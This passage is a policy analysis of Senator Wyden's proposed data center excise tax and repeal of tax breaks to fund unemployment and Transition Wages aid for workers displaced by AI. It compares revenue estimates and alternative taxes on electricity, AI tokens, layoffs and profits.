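Leddy quotes Scott Lincicome, also of the Cato Institute, who warned that if the United States blocks data centers, the business "picks up overseas instead". He was describing a block on construction, whereas Wyden's plan would still let companies build in the United States if they paid the tax. Lincicome also expects demand to be strong enough for companies to build data centers in the United States "without all the subsidies". That supports Wyden's case for ending the tax breaks, but a site that is profitable without a subsidy could still become unprofitable under a new tax.

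At 1 percent, the tax would probably move few projects abroad, because the savings would be small compared with the cost and risk of building in another country. At 4 percent, training sites with thin margins would be more likely to move. The risk of losing projects would also grow if other countries made electricity and permits easier to get. Congress could reduce the incentive to leave by taxing computing that foreign sites sell to U.S. customers, as Wyden's staff proposed for data centers in space. Donald Trump's plan to tax U.S. companies that build data centers abroad could have a similar effect, depending on its rate and which projects it covered.

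## How the money would reach workers

Revenue from the data center tax package would fund the worker bill only if a law directed it there. In its October release, the Senate Finance Committee described the excise tax as a way to fund worker assistance but mentioned neither a trust fund nor an appropriation. The tax draft may still include one or the other. Otherwise, the revenue would go to the Treasury's general fund, as federal taxes do by default, and Congress could spend it on anything.

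In August the money had several possible uses. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff wrote that new revenue was needed to address higher energy prices, drained local resources and "workforce upheaval", and that the tax would support both workers and communities. Public Citizen suggested an additional tax on data centers' energy use, with some of the money used to lower utility rates for low- and moderate-income households. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complained that lawmakers were asking "which tax?" before settling what the tax was for.

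### What a legal link would look like

Other Democrats have been more explicit. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes a dedicated federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (2026), a draft from Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon, would tax data centers' electricity and assign one-fifth of the revenue to the Superfund, which pays to clean up hazardous waste. The draft does this in a single sentence of tax law, and a similar sentence in Wyden's package could assign the excise tax revenue to worker aid.

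Like Wyden, Mark Warner split his plan into two bills. The second, the U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026), would create a board to support training. Although the bills are separate, the second ties its five years of funding to temporary tax changes for AI data centers, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026).

When a tax finances a trust fund, the Treasury credits the fund with the amount collected, and the law lists what the fund may pay for. Agencies also need an appropriation, which is legal permission to spend. A permanent appropriation lets them pay benefits every year without another vote, while an annual one lets Congress reduce or withhold the money. Congress can also change the list of uses later, or add general revenue when a fund runs short, as it has repeatedly done for highways.

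The appropriation matters more to a displaced worker than the account that receives the tax revenue. The table shows what would happen under two possible designs.

| What Congress passes | Benefits have their own permanent appropriation | Federal benefits can come only from a data center trust fund |
|---|---|---|
| Both drafts | Workers get full benefits even if the tax raises too little | Workers get benefits until the fund runs out |
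| Only the tax package | Workers get nothing new, and the deficit falls | Workers get nothing new, and the money accumulates |
| Only the worker bill | Workers get full benefits, and the government borrows or uses other taxes | Workers get the new state minimums but no new federal payments |

The U.S. Senate draft of the worker bill seems closer to the first design. Its table of contents lists no new fund but does list "full Federal funding" of extended benefits, the extra weeks that states pay when unemployment is high. The bill's predecessor, the U.S. Senate's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025*, provided that funding by amending a 1970 law on extended benefits. Under that law, the federal share comes from an account that is funded by employers' payroll taxes and can borrow from the general fund. If the new bill keeps that arrangement, unemployed workers could get the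 longer benefits without a data center tax.

### How employers pay for unemployment insurance now

States run unemployment insurance under federal rules, and employers pay for almost all of it. The federal payroll tax is 6 percent of the first $7,000 of each worker's annual wages. Employers in states that follow the federal rules get a credit of up to 5.4 percentage points, which usually leaves 0.6 percent, or $42 per worker. The federal tax pays for running the system, the federal share of extended benefits, and loans to states that run out of money.

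State payroll taxes pay for regular unemployment benefits. Employers pay these taxes, and in a few states workers do too. Each state sets its own rates and decides how much of a worker's wages to tax. An employer's rate generally rises when workers it laid off collect benefits, a practice called experience rating.

A data center tax would break that connection. If an insurer replaced 500 claims processors with AI that runs on rented servers, its state payroll tax rate would probably rise because those workers would collect regular unemployment benefits. But if the data center tax paid for Transition Wages, the cost of retraining them would fall on data center operators and their customers, including customers that had laid off no one. The insurer would contribute only by paying slightly more for computing.

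On the other hand, payroll taxes are a poor way to pay for the effects of automation. An employer that replaces a worker with software stops paying payroll tax on that job, though its tax rate for the remaining workers may rise. Ramzanali warns that AI job losses would shrink the tax base. Receipts from data centers would probably grow as companies used more AI, so the tax could raise more money as the need for aid increased.

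### Minimum standards for state benefits

The first title of the worker bill would make states raise their regular unemployment benefits and offer them for at least 26 weeks. The weekly benefit would be at least 75 percent of a worker's average weekly wage in the best-paid quarter of the base period, the year or so of earnings that a state examines. States could still cap the weekly benefit, but at no less than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage.

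In a state where the average wage is $1,300 a week, the cap would be $867. Someone who earned $1,000 a week would get $750. A software engineer who earned $3,000 a week would get $867, or 29 percent of the lost wage. High earners may be common among workers displaced by AI, since Blake reports that AI-related job cuts have been concentrated in technology.

The changes would be largest in states with low benefits. Florida has long paid no more than $275 a week, for as little as 12 weeks when unemployment is low, or $3,300 in total. If the state's average weekly wage were $1,300, a worker at the new cap could collect about $22,500 over 26 weeks.

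Several other rules would help people with irregular work:

- States could not refuse benefits just because someone wants part-time work, as long as the person seeks at least 20 hours a week or half their usual hours, whichever is less.
- Someone who finds a little work could keep more of the benefit, because states would have to ignore earnings of up to one-third of the weekly amount. With a $600 benefit and $300 of earnings, only $100 could count against the benefit.
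- States would have to count the most recent full quarter of earnings if a worker would not qualify without it.
- They would have to look further back for someone who missed work because of illness or caregiving.

States would have until January 1, 2028 to comply with these rules, which the bill would add to the conditions for the federal payroll tax credit. If a state refused and lost the credit, its employers' federal tax could rise from $42 to $420 per worker.

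The sections that set the minimums provide no federal money for them. Florida employers would therefore pay for the higher benefits there through state payroll taxes, even if data centers paid billions to the federal government. To change that, Congress would have to send some of the data center revenue to the states.

### Longer benefits and the jobseeker's allowance

Unemployed workers could collect benefits for up to 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5 percent, according to Blake. Current law already allows extra weeks in a downturn, although CBS News describes the plan as doubling the length of benefits. A state that offers 26 weeks of regular benefits can add 13 weeks, or 20 if it has adopted an optional rule for very high unemployment. In a state with that rule, the maximum would rise from 46 weeks to 52. A worker with only 12 weeks of regular benefits would gain much more,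 because current law limits the extra weeks to a share of the regular ones.

The bill would also change the triggers, the unemployment levels that start the extra weeks of benefits. Under current law, unemployment usually has to be both high and higher than in recent years. If it stays high for long enough, it no longer meets the second condition, so the extra weeks can end while jobs are still scarce.

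Since 1950, national unemployment has reached 8.5 percent only in the mid-1970s, the early 1980s, the years after the 2008 financial crisis, and the 2020 pandemic. If the bill keeps the current practice of using each state's own unemployment rate, a state in a local slump could reach that level sooner. But if AI eliminated jobs in a few occupations while other employers kept hiring, the overall rate might never get that high. A translator could then be out of work for a year without qualifying for these extra weeks of benefits.

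The jobseeker's allowance would go to people not covered by regular unemployment insurance, including gig workers. The 2025 bill had a similar allowance, and the Office of Senator Bennet (2025) listed self-employed people and new entrants to the labor force among those it would cover. A recent graduate who cannot find a first job because employers are using AI for entry-level work has not been laid off, so an allowance like this could be the graduate's only help.

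The 2025 allowance would have started at $250 a week in 2027 for people actively looking for work, with more when unemployment was high, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. The Senate Finance Committee did not give an amount in its October release. At $250 a week, the allowance would cost $13 billion a year for every million people receiving it at any given time.

### Transition Wages

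Transition Wages are the part of the worker bill aimed most directly at AI. Transition Wages and the change to the earned income tax credit were not in the 2025 bill. A separate pilot program would help trainees with tuition.

News reports differ on how long the payments would last. Blake reports up to 26 additional weeks, but also cites a Roll Call article that describes income support for up to two years. Adding up the benefits does not explain the difference, because 26 weeks each of regular benefits, extended benefits and Transition Wages would total 78 weeks, half a year short of two years.

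How long the aid lasts would determine which training people could afford. Someone could finish a commercial driving course or a short technical certificate within 26 weeks, but a nursing degree usually takes at least two years. A displaced office worker with rent to pay might choose the shorter course even if the degree would lead to a better job.

A worker's total benefit also depends on the weekly amount, which the committee's release does not include. At $500 a week, close to the average unemployment benefit today, a worker would receive $13,000 over 26 weeks or $52,000 over two years.

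### Showing that AI caused the job loss

To receive Transition Wages, a worker would have to be displaced by what the Senate Finance Committee calls "AI disruption". In its release, the committee does not explain how a worker would show this, and the proof required could determine how many people the program reaches.

A layoff often has several causes. A company might lose a large customer, buy an AI system and move some work abroad in the same year, and then close a 40-person support office. Its managers may not know which of those jobs would have survived without the AI. A worker would know even less, because the employer holds the relevant budgets and plans.

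Congress faced a similar problem with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Workers, their union or their employer had to petition the Labor Department, which investigated whether trade had contributed to the layoffs. According to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), the program failed to reach many of the workers it was meant to help. The program stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022.

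Trade leaves records, such as customs counts of imports and the new location of a factory that moves abroad, but an employer can adopt AI without telling anyone. The employer may also eliminate jobs slowly, by not replacing people who leave or by giving one person work that three people used to do.

Congress could ask employers to state the cause of each layoff. Employers would have little reason to blame AI if doing so brought bad publicity or a lawsuit, but they might blame it for almost every layoff if that brought their workers extra benefits at no cost to the company. Employers have a reason to dispute regular unemployment claims because experience rating can raise their taxes when former workers collect benefits. A data center tax would give them no such reason to dispute claims for Transition Wages.

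A list of affected occupations would be simpler. If the Labor Department put customer service on the list, anyone laid off from a customer service job would qualify without further proof. But the list would cover some people who lost their jobs for other reasons and exclude workers in occupations the department had not yet studied. It would also need frequent updates, because AI capabilities change quickly.

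Congress could instead drop the test and pay anyone who lost a job and enrolled in approved training. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* calls for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason". According to PolicyRisk, Warner's bill would give priority to dislocated workers, recent graduates and people whose wages have fallen, all of whom are easier to identify than people displaced by AI. A program without the test would cost more but pay people sooner, because no one would have to investigate why they were laid off.

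Even without such a test, many people who qualify for unemployment insurance never apply. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* attributes this partly to confusion about the rules and partly to a complicated application process. Asking applicants to prove what their employer did with AI would probably discourage more of them.

### How much the tax might raise

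The October release gives no cost for the worker bill and no revenue figure for the tax, but the tax revenue can be roughly estimated from companies' published sales.

Amazon's cloud division took in about $129 billion in 2025, and Google's took in about $59 billion. Microsoft reported more than $75 billion for its Azure cloud business in the year that ended in June 2025. The total is about $262 billion, which includes revenue from data centers abroad and from Google's office software. The table is based on the assumption that 60 percent of the total would be taxable in the United States.

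The largest companies would also owe tax on computing they use themselves. In the earlier example of a $10 billion site, the deemed minimum was $2.04 billion, or about 20 cents for each dollar of assets. The table applies that ratio to an assumed $500 billion of U.S. data center assets that companies use for their own services. It uses an assumed $40 billion of taxable receipts for all other operators.

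| Source of receipts | Assumed taxable amount | Revenue from each percentage point of tax |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud sales by Amazon, Microsoft and Google | $157 billion | $1.6 billion |
| The largest companies' own use | $102 billion | $1 billion |
| Other operators | $40 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Total | $299 billion | $3 billion |

A 1 percent tax would therefore raise about $3 billion a year and a 4 percent tax about $12 billion. Relief for older assets would lower these amounts somewhat. Congress's official estimate would probably be lower too, because its estimators usually subtract about a quarter of an excise tax's revenue to account for the resulting drop in income and payroll tax revenue.

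The cloud figures are also from 2025, and the industry is growing fast. If taxable receipts grew by 25 percent a year, the revenue would nearly double in three years. New construction would add to it even without new customers. Wyden's staff expected hyperscalers to spend $700 billion in 2026. If half of that went into U.S. data centers for their own use, each percentage point of tax would raise another $700 million a year.

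At 3 percent, the tax would raise about $9 billion a year. That is more than the roughly $6 billion to $7 billion raised by the basic federal payroll tax for unemployment insurance, but much less than federal and state governments spend on unemployment benefits in years of high unemployment.

| Fiscal year | Approximate spending on unemployment benefits | Share that $9 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|
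| 2019, with low unemployment | $28 billion | 32% |
| 2010, after the financial crisis | $160 billion | 6% |
| 2020, during the pandemic | $475 billion | 2% |

The tax would not have to cover all of this spending, because employers would still pay their payroll taxes. It could cover a modest Transition Wages program. At $500 a week, $9 billion would support about 690,000 people for 26 weeks, or about 170,000 for two years, if none of it went to tuition or administration. Employers lay off or discharge roughly 20 million people in an ordinary year, so the money could support about 3.5 percent of them for 26 weeks.

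In a recession, the tax could not pay for all the aid to workers. If 3 million people each collected 26 extra weeks of benefits at $500 a week, the cost would be $39 billion, more than four times the $9 billion that a 3 percent tax would raise. The jobseeker's allowance alone could use up that $9 billion if only about 700,000 people received $250 a week for a year.

Ending bonus depreciation could add about $66 billion over ten years, by the earlier estimate. Because most of that money would come in the first few years, Congress could use it to start a program but not to sustain a permanent benefit.

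### Would the revenue last through a recession?

In an ordinary recession, data center receipts might hold up well. Companies rarely turn off their email or payroll systems when sales fall, and many sign multiyear cloud contracts. Amazon's cloud sales grew about 30 percent in 2020, although that recession was unusual because so many people worked and shopped from home.

The deemed minimum would also make the revenue steadier. If a large operator's site had a minimum of $200 million and its receipts fell by half, from $300 million to $150 million, the operator would still owe tax on $200 million, so its tax on the site would fall by only a third. Smaller operators have no minimum, so their tax would fall as fast as their receipts.

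A collapse in AI investment would be more dangerous because it would reduce the tax's revenue just as laid-off construction workers and technology staff were filing for benefits. AI developers might cancel contracts or go bankrupt, and cloud companies might close sites and retire equipment, which would lower both their receipts and their minimums.

If AI displaced workers because it was working well, tax revenue and claims for aid would probably rise together. A data center tax suits this situation best, but the revenue might still not cover the claims. For example, a company could replace an employee who earned $60,000 a year with $5,000 of computing a year. A 3 percent tax on that computing would raise $150 a year, while 26 weeks of Transition Wages at $500 a week would cost $13,000.

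Claims can also rise much faster than the revenue from any tax. In the 2020 shutdowns, new claims jumped from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million, according to NELP's *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026). The previous record was 695,000, in October 1982. Congress responded to the 2020 surge with three emergency programs, which covered more people, added weeks of benefits and increased the weekly payment.

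A trust fund could build up money for such a crisis. If it saved $9 billion a year for ten years, it would have $90 billion before interest, a little more than half of what unemployment benefits cost in 2010. But Transition Wages would draw on the same revenue in the meantime. The fund would also normally hold Treasury bonds, which the government would probably have to borrow to repay during a recession.

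For workers, the automatic start of the extra benefits would matter more. In 2020 Congress had to pass emergency programs after layoffs had begun, and states then had to set them up on old computer systems. If the worker bill's triggers and permanent funding were already law, states could start paying the extra weeks of benefits as soon as unemployment reached the required level, even if the data center tax raised little that year.

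## Why tax data centers rather than electricity, AI use or profits

Wyden would tax companies that run data centers to fund aid for people who lose their jobs to AI. Congress could instead tax the electricity data centers use, the AI services that run on them, employers that cut jobs, or the profits of companies and investors. Each tax would fall on different companies and give them different incentives.

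### The case for charging data centers

The Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff wanted to raise revenue "in a targeted and administrable way", and data centers are easy to find. Each is a large building with permits, a grid connection and an electricity meter. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a site can move the servers but not the building or the power lines. An AI model, by contrast, is a set of files that a company can copy to another country.

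The biggest owners can also afford to pay. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. About $68 billion of that went to the four hyperscalers. By the earlier estimate, a 3 percent excise tax would raise about $9 billion a year from the whole industry.

The staff also wrote that developers harm local communities by buying land that could have held houses, competing with factories for skilled workers, straining water supplies and raising energy prices. A data center can cause these problems whether it runs AI or stores email, so it makes sense to charge every operator. But receipts are a crude measure of the damage, because a quiet site in a rainy region would owe as much as a noisy one in a desert if their receipts were the same.

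Data centers are linked to jobs because companies are building many of them for technologies that could cause "substantial workforce upheaval", in the staff's words. Most commercial AI runs in data centers, so the tax would reach it no matter who made the model or whether the maker earns a profit. Congress would not need to define AI in law, and the revenue would probably grow along with AI use.

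### The loose link to layoffs

Much of the work data centers do is unrelated to AI or job losses. Suppose a hospital spends $1 million a year on cloud storage for medical scans, and a call center spends $1 million a year on AI that replaces its staff. If data center operators passed a 2 percent tax on to them in full, each would pay about $20,000 more a year, even though the hospital laid off no one.

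A data center's operator doesn't decide whether its customers lay off workers. One employer might use an AI service to handle more customers with the same staff, and another might use the same service to cut its staff in half. The tax would hardly affect that choice. An employer that can replace a $60,000 job with $5,000 of computing would still do so if the tax added $100.

Voters may have employers in mind when they support taxing AI. Ramzanali cites a June survey in which 69 percent of working-class voters favored taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to pay for worker support. Those corporations could be banks or insurers that own no data centers. He also cites a poll closer to Wyden's plan, in which 64 percent of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies.

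Ramzanali's list of options includes a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers, both of which employers would pay. A layoff tax would put the cost on the company that laid workers off. But it could make employers more reluctant to hire, and they could avoid it by not replacing people who leave. For a surcharge limited to AI layoffs, the government would have to determine why each job disappeared, as it would for Transition Wages.

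Wyden's tax can fund aid without being closely linked to layoffs, since Congress often pays for relief with money from people who did not cause the harm. But if that is the justification, the main reasons to tax data centers are that their owners can pay and that the tax is easy to collect. A broader tax on profits might then work just as well.

### Is AI displacing workers yet?

The evidence so far does not show broad job losses from AI. Blake wrote in late October that AI had not yet caused widespread unemployment. The labor researcher Liya Palagashvili told a Senate hearing in July that the early evidence did not show such losses, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026).

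Palagashvili saw weakness among young workers in the fields most exposed to AI, but the data looked more like slower hiring than layoffs. Some of the slowdown may have started before companies released the major generative AI models, which would point to other causes. Another witness, Ken Clark of the workforce group EmployIndy, said AI was reshaping far more jobs than it was replacing. He was more worried that workers would lose the early jobs where they gain experience.

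Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in May that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). OpenAI benefits when people worry less about its products, so hiring data are better evidence than Altman's opinion.

But those data are poor. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026), Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called the data on AI's effects "fragmented and incomplete". Palagashvili urged the government to link companies' survey answers about AI to their hiring and wages, so that researchers could compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. Without such comparisons, researchers could easily miss a gradual loss of jobs in a few occupations, though not mass layoffs.

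A bill from Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, would add questions about AI to federal surveys. It would also require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. That could help the government identify people for Transition Wages, but not graduates whom employers never hired.

If AI's main effect on jobs is to slow hiring, a layoff tax would miss most of it. A data center tax would raise money either way, but much of that money might come in before many workers needed help. The Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* argues against tailoring tax policy to the most extreme AI scenarios and for reforms that would be sound in any of them. That is a reasonable objection to a tax that Congress would justify only by job losses, but it is weaker against the part of Wyden's plan that ends tax breaks.

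### The other taxes on offer

Several Democrats have proposed other taxes. The most developed are an electricity tax from Andrea Salinas and a tax on AI use from Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The table compares these with Wyden's tax and some broader options.

| Tax | Who would pay | What it would discourage | Ways to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
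| Wyden's receipts tax | Data center operators | Selling computing from U.S. sites and, for the largest companies, building them | Use foreign sites; stay below the thresholds |
| Salinas's electricity tax | Data centers above 1 megawatt | Using electricity | Use foreign sites; divide a site into very small facilities |
| Virginia's electricity tax | Data center operators in Virginia | Using electricity there | Build in another state |
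| Warren's energy tax | Data center operators, with the largest paying most | Using energy and growing larger | Divide a large company, unless the law counts affiliates together |
| Casar's AI tax | Major AI companies and some businesses that run their own models | Using AI | Hide AI sales inside other products; deny that AI reduced staff costs |
| Layoff tax | Employers | Layoffs, and to some extent hiring | Leave jobs empty when people quit; use contractors |
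| Higher taxes on profits and capital | Profitable companies and investors | Some investment | Move profits abroad; hold assets until death |

Ramzanali also lists taxes on computer equipment and AI chips. A chip tax would fall more heavily on AI than Wyden's tax would, because AI chips are expensive, but it would raise the most money during a building boom and much less afterward. An AI revenue tax would not apply to email and payroll systems, but the government would have to decide how much of a software subscription's price was for AI.

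### Taxes on electricity

Salinas's bill, H.R. 10102, would charge 1 cent for every kilowatt-hour a data center uses. The *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) imposes the tax "on each data center" without specifying whether the owner, operator or tenant pays. But the amount would be easy to calculate, because a meter measures electricity use even when a company sells no computing. This tax would therefore not need anything like Wyden's deemed minimum.

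A company could not avoid the tax by generating power on site, because the tax applies to all electricity the data center uses. A company would have to split a 100-megawatt site into at least 100 facilities to make each one small enough to be exempt. The bill has no exclusion for internet infrastructure, so the tax would probably apply to a large telecommunications switching building.

The 1-cent rate would encourage companies to use less electricity, but not to use cleaner power or avoid the hours when the grid is most strained. Power from a solar farm at noon and from a gas plant on a hot evening would be taxed at the same rate.

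Salinas expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy. A tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would raise that much from 176 billion kilowatt-hours, which is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate of U.S. data center use in 2023. Public Citizen cites estimates that demand could double or triple by 2028. If it does, the tax would raise about $3.5 billion to $5.3 billion a year.

Salinas's bill would divide the revenue equally among five federal funds, which pay for land conservation, affordable housing, hazardous waste cleanup, highways, and loan guarantees for energy technology. Under the original projection, each fund would get about $352 million a year. The bill ties its revenue to specific uses more firmly than Wyden's plan does, but those uses mostly address the local and environmental costs of data centers, and none of the money would be set aside for displaced workers.

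Virginia already has an electricity tax on data centers, which Taylor (2026), in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*, calls the first statewide tax of its kind. The rate is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the tax also covers power that data centers generate themselves, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers*. The tax lasts two years and can raise no more than $600 million a year, so electricity use above about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year would bring in no additional revenue.

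Virginia kept a sales tax exemption that costs the state about three times as much as the new tax can raise. TaxProf Blog describes the compromise as essentially what industry lobbyists asked for. Companies accepted a tax in return for keeping a subsidy worth more than the tax, whereas Wyden would impose a tax and take subsidies away. Virginia's experience is weak evidence that the industry would accept his plan.

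The Virginia Senate had earlier proposed charging data centers a fee based on the capacity of their diesel generators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). That fee would have given companies a reason to install less backup power but not to use less electricity from the grid.

Elizabeth Warren's proposed energy tax on data centers would charge the largest operators the most, according to Particle.news' *Warren Proposes Energy Tax on Data Centers to Fund Worker Protections*. Warren would combine it with a wealth tax and higher taxes on companies and capital gains. In passages quoted by Common Dreams, she lists universal health care, free education, a jobs guarantee and stronger unemployment insurance as uses for the money. The energy tax could pay for only a small part of that list.

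Public Citizen wants Wyden to add an energy tax to the receipts tax. It suggested adjusting the energy tax from year to year if a data center's owner or operator lowers residential electricity rates by at least 1 percent. That condition would be hard to apply, because utilities and state regulators set those rates. If rates fell because fuel became cheaper, a data center might get a tax cut even though its owner or operator had done nothing to lower them.

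### The bill for a 100-megawatt site

The electricity tax depends only on how much power a site uses, while the receipts tax depends on what the site earns. Suppose a data center can draw 100 megawatts, including cooling, and uses 80 percent of that on average. In a year, it would use about 701 million kilowatt-hours and owe $7 million under Salinas's bill.

The next table compares that bill with a receipts tax for three kinds of site. Receipts in the middle row are estimated from the ratio of revenue to electricity use at Walczak's model site, and those in the other rows are assumptions. No exclusion, relief or deemed minimum is applied.

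| Type of site | Assumed yearly receipts | Electricity tax at 1 cent | Receipts tax at 1% | Receipts tax at 2% | Receipts tax at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord that sells space and power | $200 million | $7 million | $2 million | $4 million | $8 million |
| General cloud computing | $550 million | $7 million | $5.5 million | $11 million | $22 million |
| AI computing on new chips | $1.2 billion | $7 million | $12 million | $24 million | $48 million |

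If the receipts tax rate were 2 percent, a site with receipts of $350 million, or 50 cents per kilowatt-hour, would owe the same under either tax. The landlord has lower receipts, so it would owe more under the electricity tax. The AI site would owe more than three times as much under the receipts tax as under the electricity tax. If Congress adopted both taxes, as Public Citizen suggested, the landlord would owe $11 million and the AI site $31 million.

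A receipts tax therefore collects more from sites that do valuable AI work, even though it applies to other computing too. An electricity tax gives sites a stronger reason to save power. If the AI site cut its electricity use by 10 percent, it would save $700,000 a year in electricity tax, but its receipts tax would not change unless its sales did.

A hyperscaler that pays on the deemed minimum would save some tax, because electricity is one of the costs in the formula. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 10 percent cut in electricity use would lower its costs by $4.9 million. With a 20 percent markup and a 2 percent rate, its tax would fall by about $118,000. Either way, the company would save much more on power than on any tax.

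### Taxes on AI use

Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 10044, would tax AI directly. Its official title describes a tax on "artificial intelligence token usage". Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. Fortune (2026) describes the proposal as an excise tax on major AI companies that would pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction, child care and elder care.

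Tokens may be hard to define for tax purposes. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin of the American Action Forum asks how anyone could identify a single token. Rep. Greg Casar says in an op-ed published by his office that AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers. But companies divide text differently, so the same sentence can be 20 tokens in one model and 25 in another.

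In an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Casar says he would also measure revenue from AI sales and charge whichever tax is higher. If a company redefined its tokens to be larger so that it had fewer to count, the tax on sales would still apply. The token tax would cover a company that gave AI away with an office software subscription and so reported little revenue from it.

The tax rate would rise with unemployment. PolicyRisk lists starting rates of 2 percent for tokens and 3 percent for transactions. Those apply while U-4 unemployment, which includes people who have given up looking for work, is 5 percent or lower. Casar wants a low tax until AI causes serious job losses. But a banking crisis or an oil shock can also raise unemployment, and the formula would then raise the tax on AI companies even if AI hadn't caused the job losses.

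Unlike Wyden's tax, Casar's would not apply to ordinary cloud storage, and it would tax more of the value of AI. Suppose a developer sells $100 million of AI services and spends $40 million of that on rented computing. A 3 percent tax on the developer's sales would raise $3 million, while a 2 percent tax on the data center operator's revenue from the rented computing would raise $800,000.

Businesses can also run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Rep. Greg Casar's office says a business that used such a model to reduce workforce costs would owe the tax on it. This rule comes closer than Wyden's plan to taxing the employer that cuts jobs. But it would be difficult to enforce, because a company could say that it adopted the model to improve its service and that the workers left for other reasons.

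Economists object that a tax on AI use falls on valuable and wasteful uses alike. Gordon and Patel, writing for the Tax Policy Center, add that the cost of a token tax can spread through the economy because businesses use AI to produce other things. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, compares a tax on computing power to a tariff and calls it "about as bad as a tax can be" by the usual standards of public finance. He concedes that it could make sense to someone who simply wants less AI. His objection also applies to Wyden's tax, since many customers who rent computing power are businesses.

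Mark Kelly's bill would tax the biggest technology companies on both AI and digital advertising, and use the money to raise unemployment benefits and pay for programs that help workers (Bramwell, 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*). Advertising has little to do with AI layoffs, but taxing it would raise money from companies such as Google and Meta without having to value the computing they use themselves.

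### Taxes on profits and capital

Cato Institute (2026) argues that the income tax is already designed to tax the gains from AI. If data centers make money, companies will owe tax on their profits and investors will owe tax when they sell their shares. Taxing profits also discourages production less than taxing sales does.

The weakness in this argument is that the tax misses much of the income. Large technology companies often pay far less than the 21 percent corporate rate. Investors can also hold shares until they die, and their heirs then owe no income tax on the increase in value up to that point. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) wants to tax more of these gains as they build up or when they pass to heirs, according to Leddy.

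Ramzanali's warning about a shrinking tax base reflects the government's reliance on taxes on labor, which provide about three-quarters of federal revenue. Current law also taxes labor more heavily than capital. As a rough example, a single worker who earns $60,000 generates about $14,200 a year in federal income and payroll taxes. If the employer replaces that worker with $5,000 of computing, its profit rises by about $59,600, including the payroll tax it no longer pays. It would owe about $12,500 on that extra profit at the full 21 percent corporate rate, or less than $4,800 at an effective rate of 8 percent, and Wyden's tax would add $100.

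Higher taxes on profits and capital would therefore replace much more of the lost revenue than a data center tax would. The Democratic staff described the excise tax and the end of the tax breaks as additions to policies such as a higher corporate tax rate.

Gordon and Patel use a National Bureau of Economic Research paper on AI and the federal debt to argue for taxing capital. The debt is now 101 percent of annual economic output, and the Congressional Budget Office projects it will reach 175 percent by 2056. In the paper's scenarios, AI lowers the 2056 figure by 39 to 49 percentage points, which still leaves it at 126 percent or more.

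The largest reduction comes in a scenario where workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to the wealthy. That is hard to reconcile with Ramzanali's warning, unless the extra growth in that scenario outweighs the lighter taxation of capital. Gordon and Patel write that if the government taxed those gains at ordinary rates, debt would fall below its current share of the economy.

### Which aims the tax fits

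Gordon and Patel want lawmakers to settle a tax's purpose first. They point out that a tax high enough to reduce AI use sharply would shrink its own base, while one that raises a lot of money would probably do little to slow AI down. Wyden's tax is the revenue-raising kind because its rate is low. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Roll Call that taxing AI would slow it down or send it elsewhere, but at a rate of 1 or 2 percent that effect would probably be small.

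Wyden's tax on data center receipts is a good choice for raising steady money soon, because the government would not have to wait for AI companies to become profitable. Gordon and Patel warn that a tax on windfall profits might take years to raise real revenue. Revenue from a receipts tax would also hold up better than revenue from an electricity tax as chips become more efficient, as long as customers keep spending as much on computing.

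Wyden's tax is a weaker way to make companies pay for local damage than the water fees and emissions taxes on Ramzanali's list, which would charge more to sites that do more harm. Wyden's tax would give a company no reason to choose quieter fans or use less water.

A tax on data centers is also poorly suited to sharing the gains from AI. A chip maker or an AI developer that rents all its servers could earn enormous profits without owing the tax. ITEP distinguishes between distributing the gains more fairly and giving the public a stake in AI companies, which would let people benefit if those companies became more valuable. Leddy says Bernie Sanders's proposed sovereign wealth fund could pay Americans directly.

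The tax would do least to prevent layoffs, and it would do little about the national debt, since even $9 billion a year is only about 0.03 percent of GDP. The case for taxing data centers is strongest if Congress wants a modest, reliable source of money for displaced workers and uses other taxes for its other goals.
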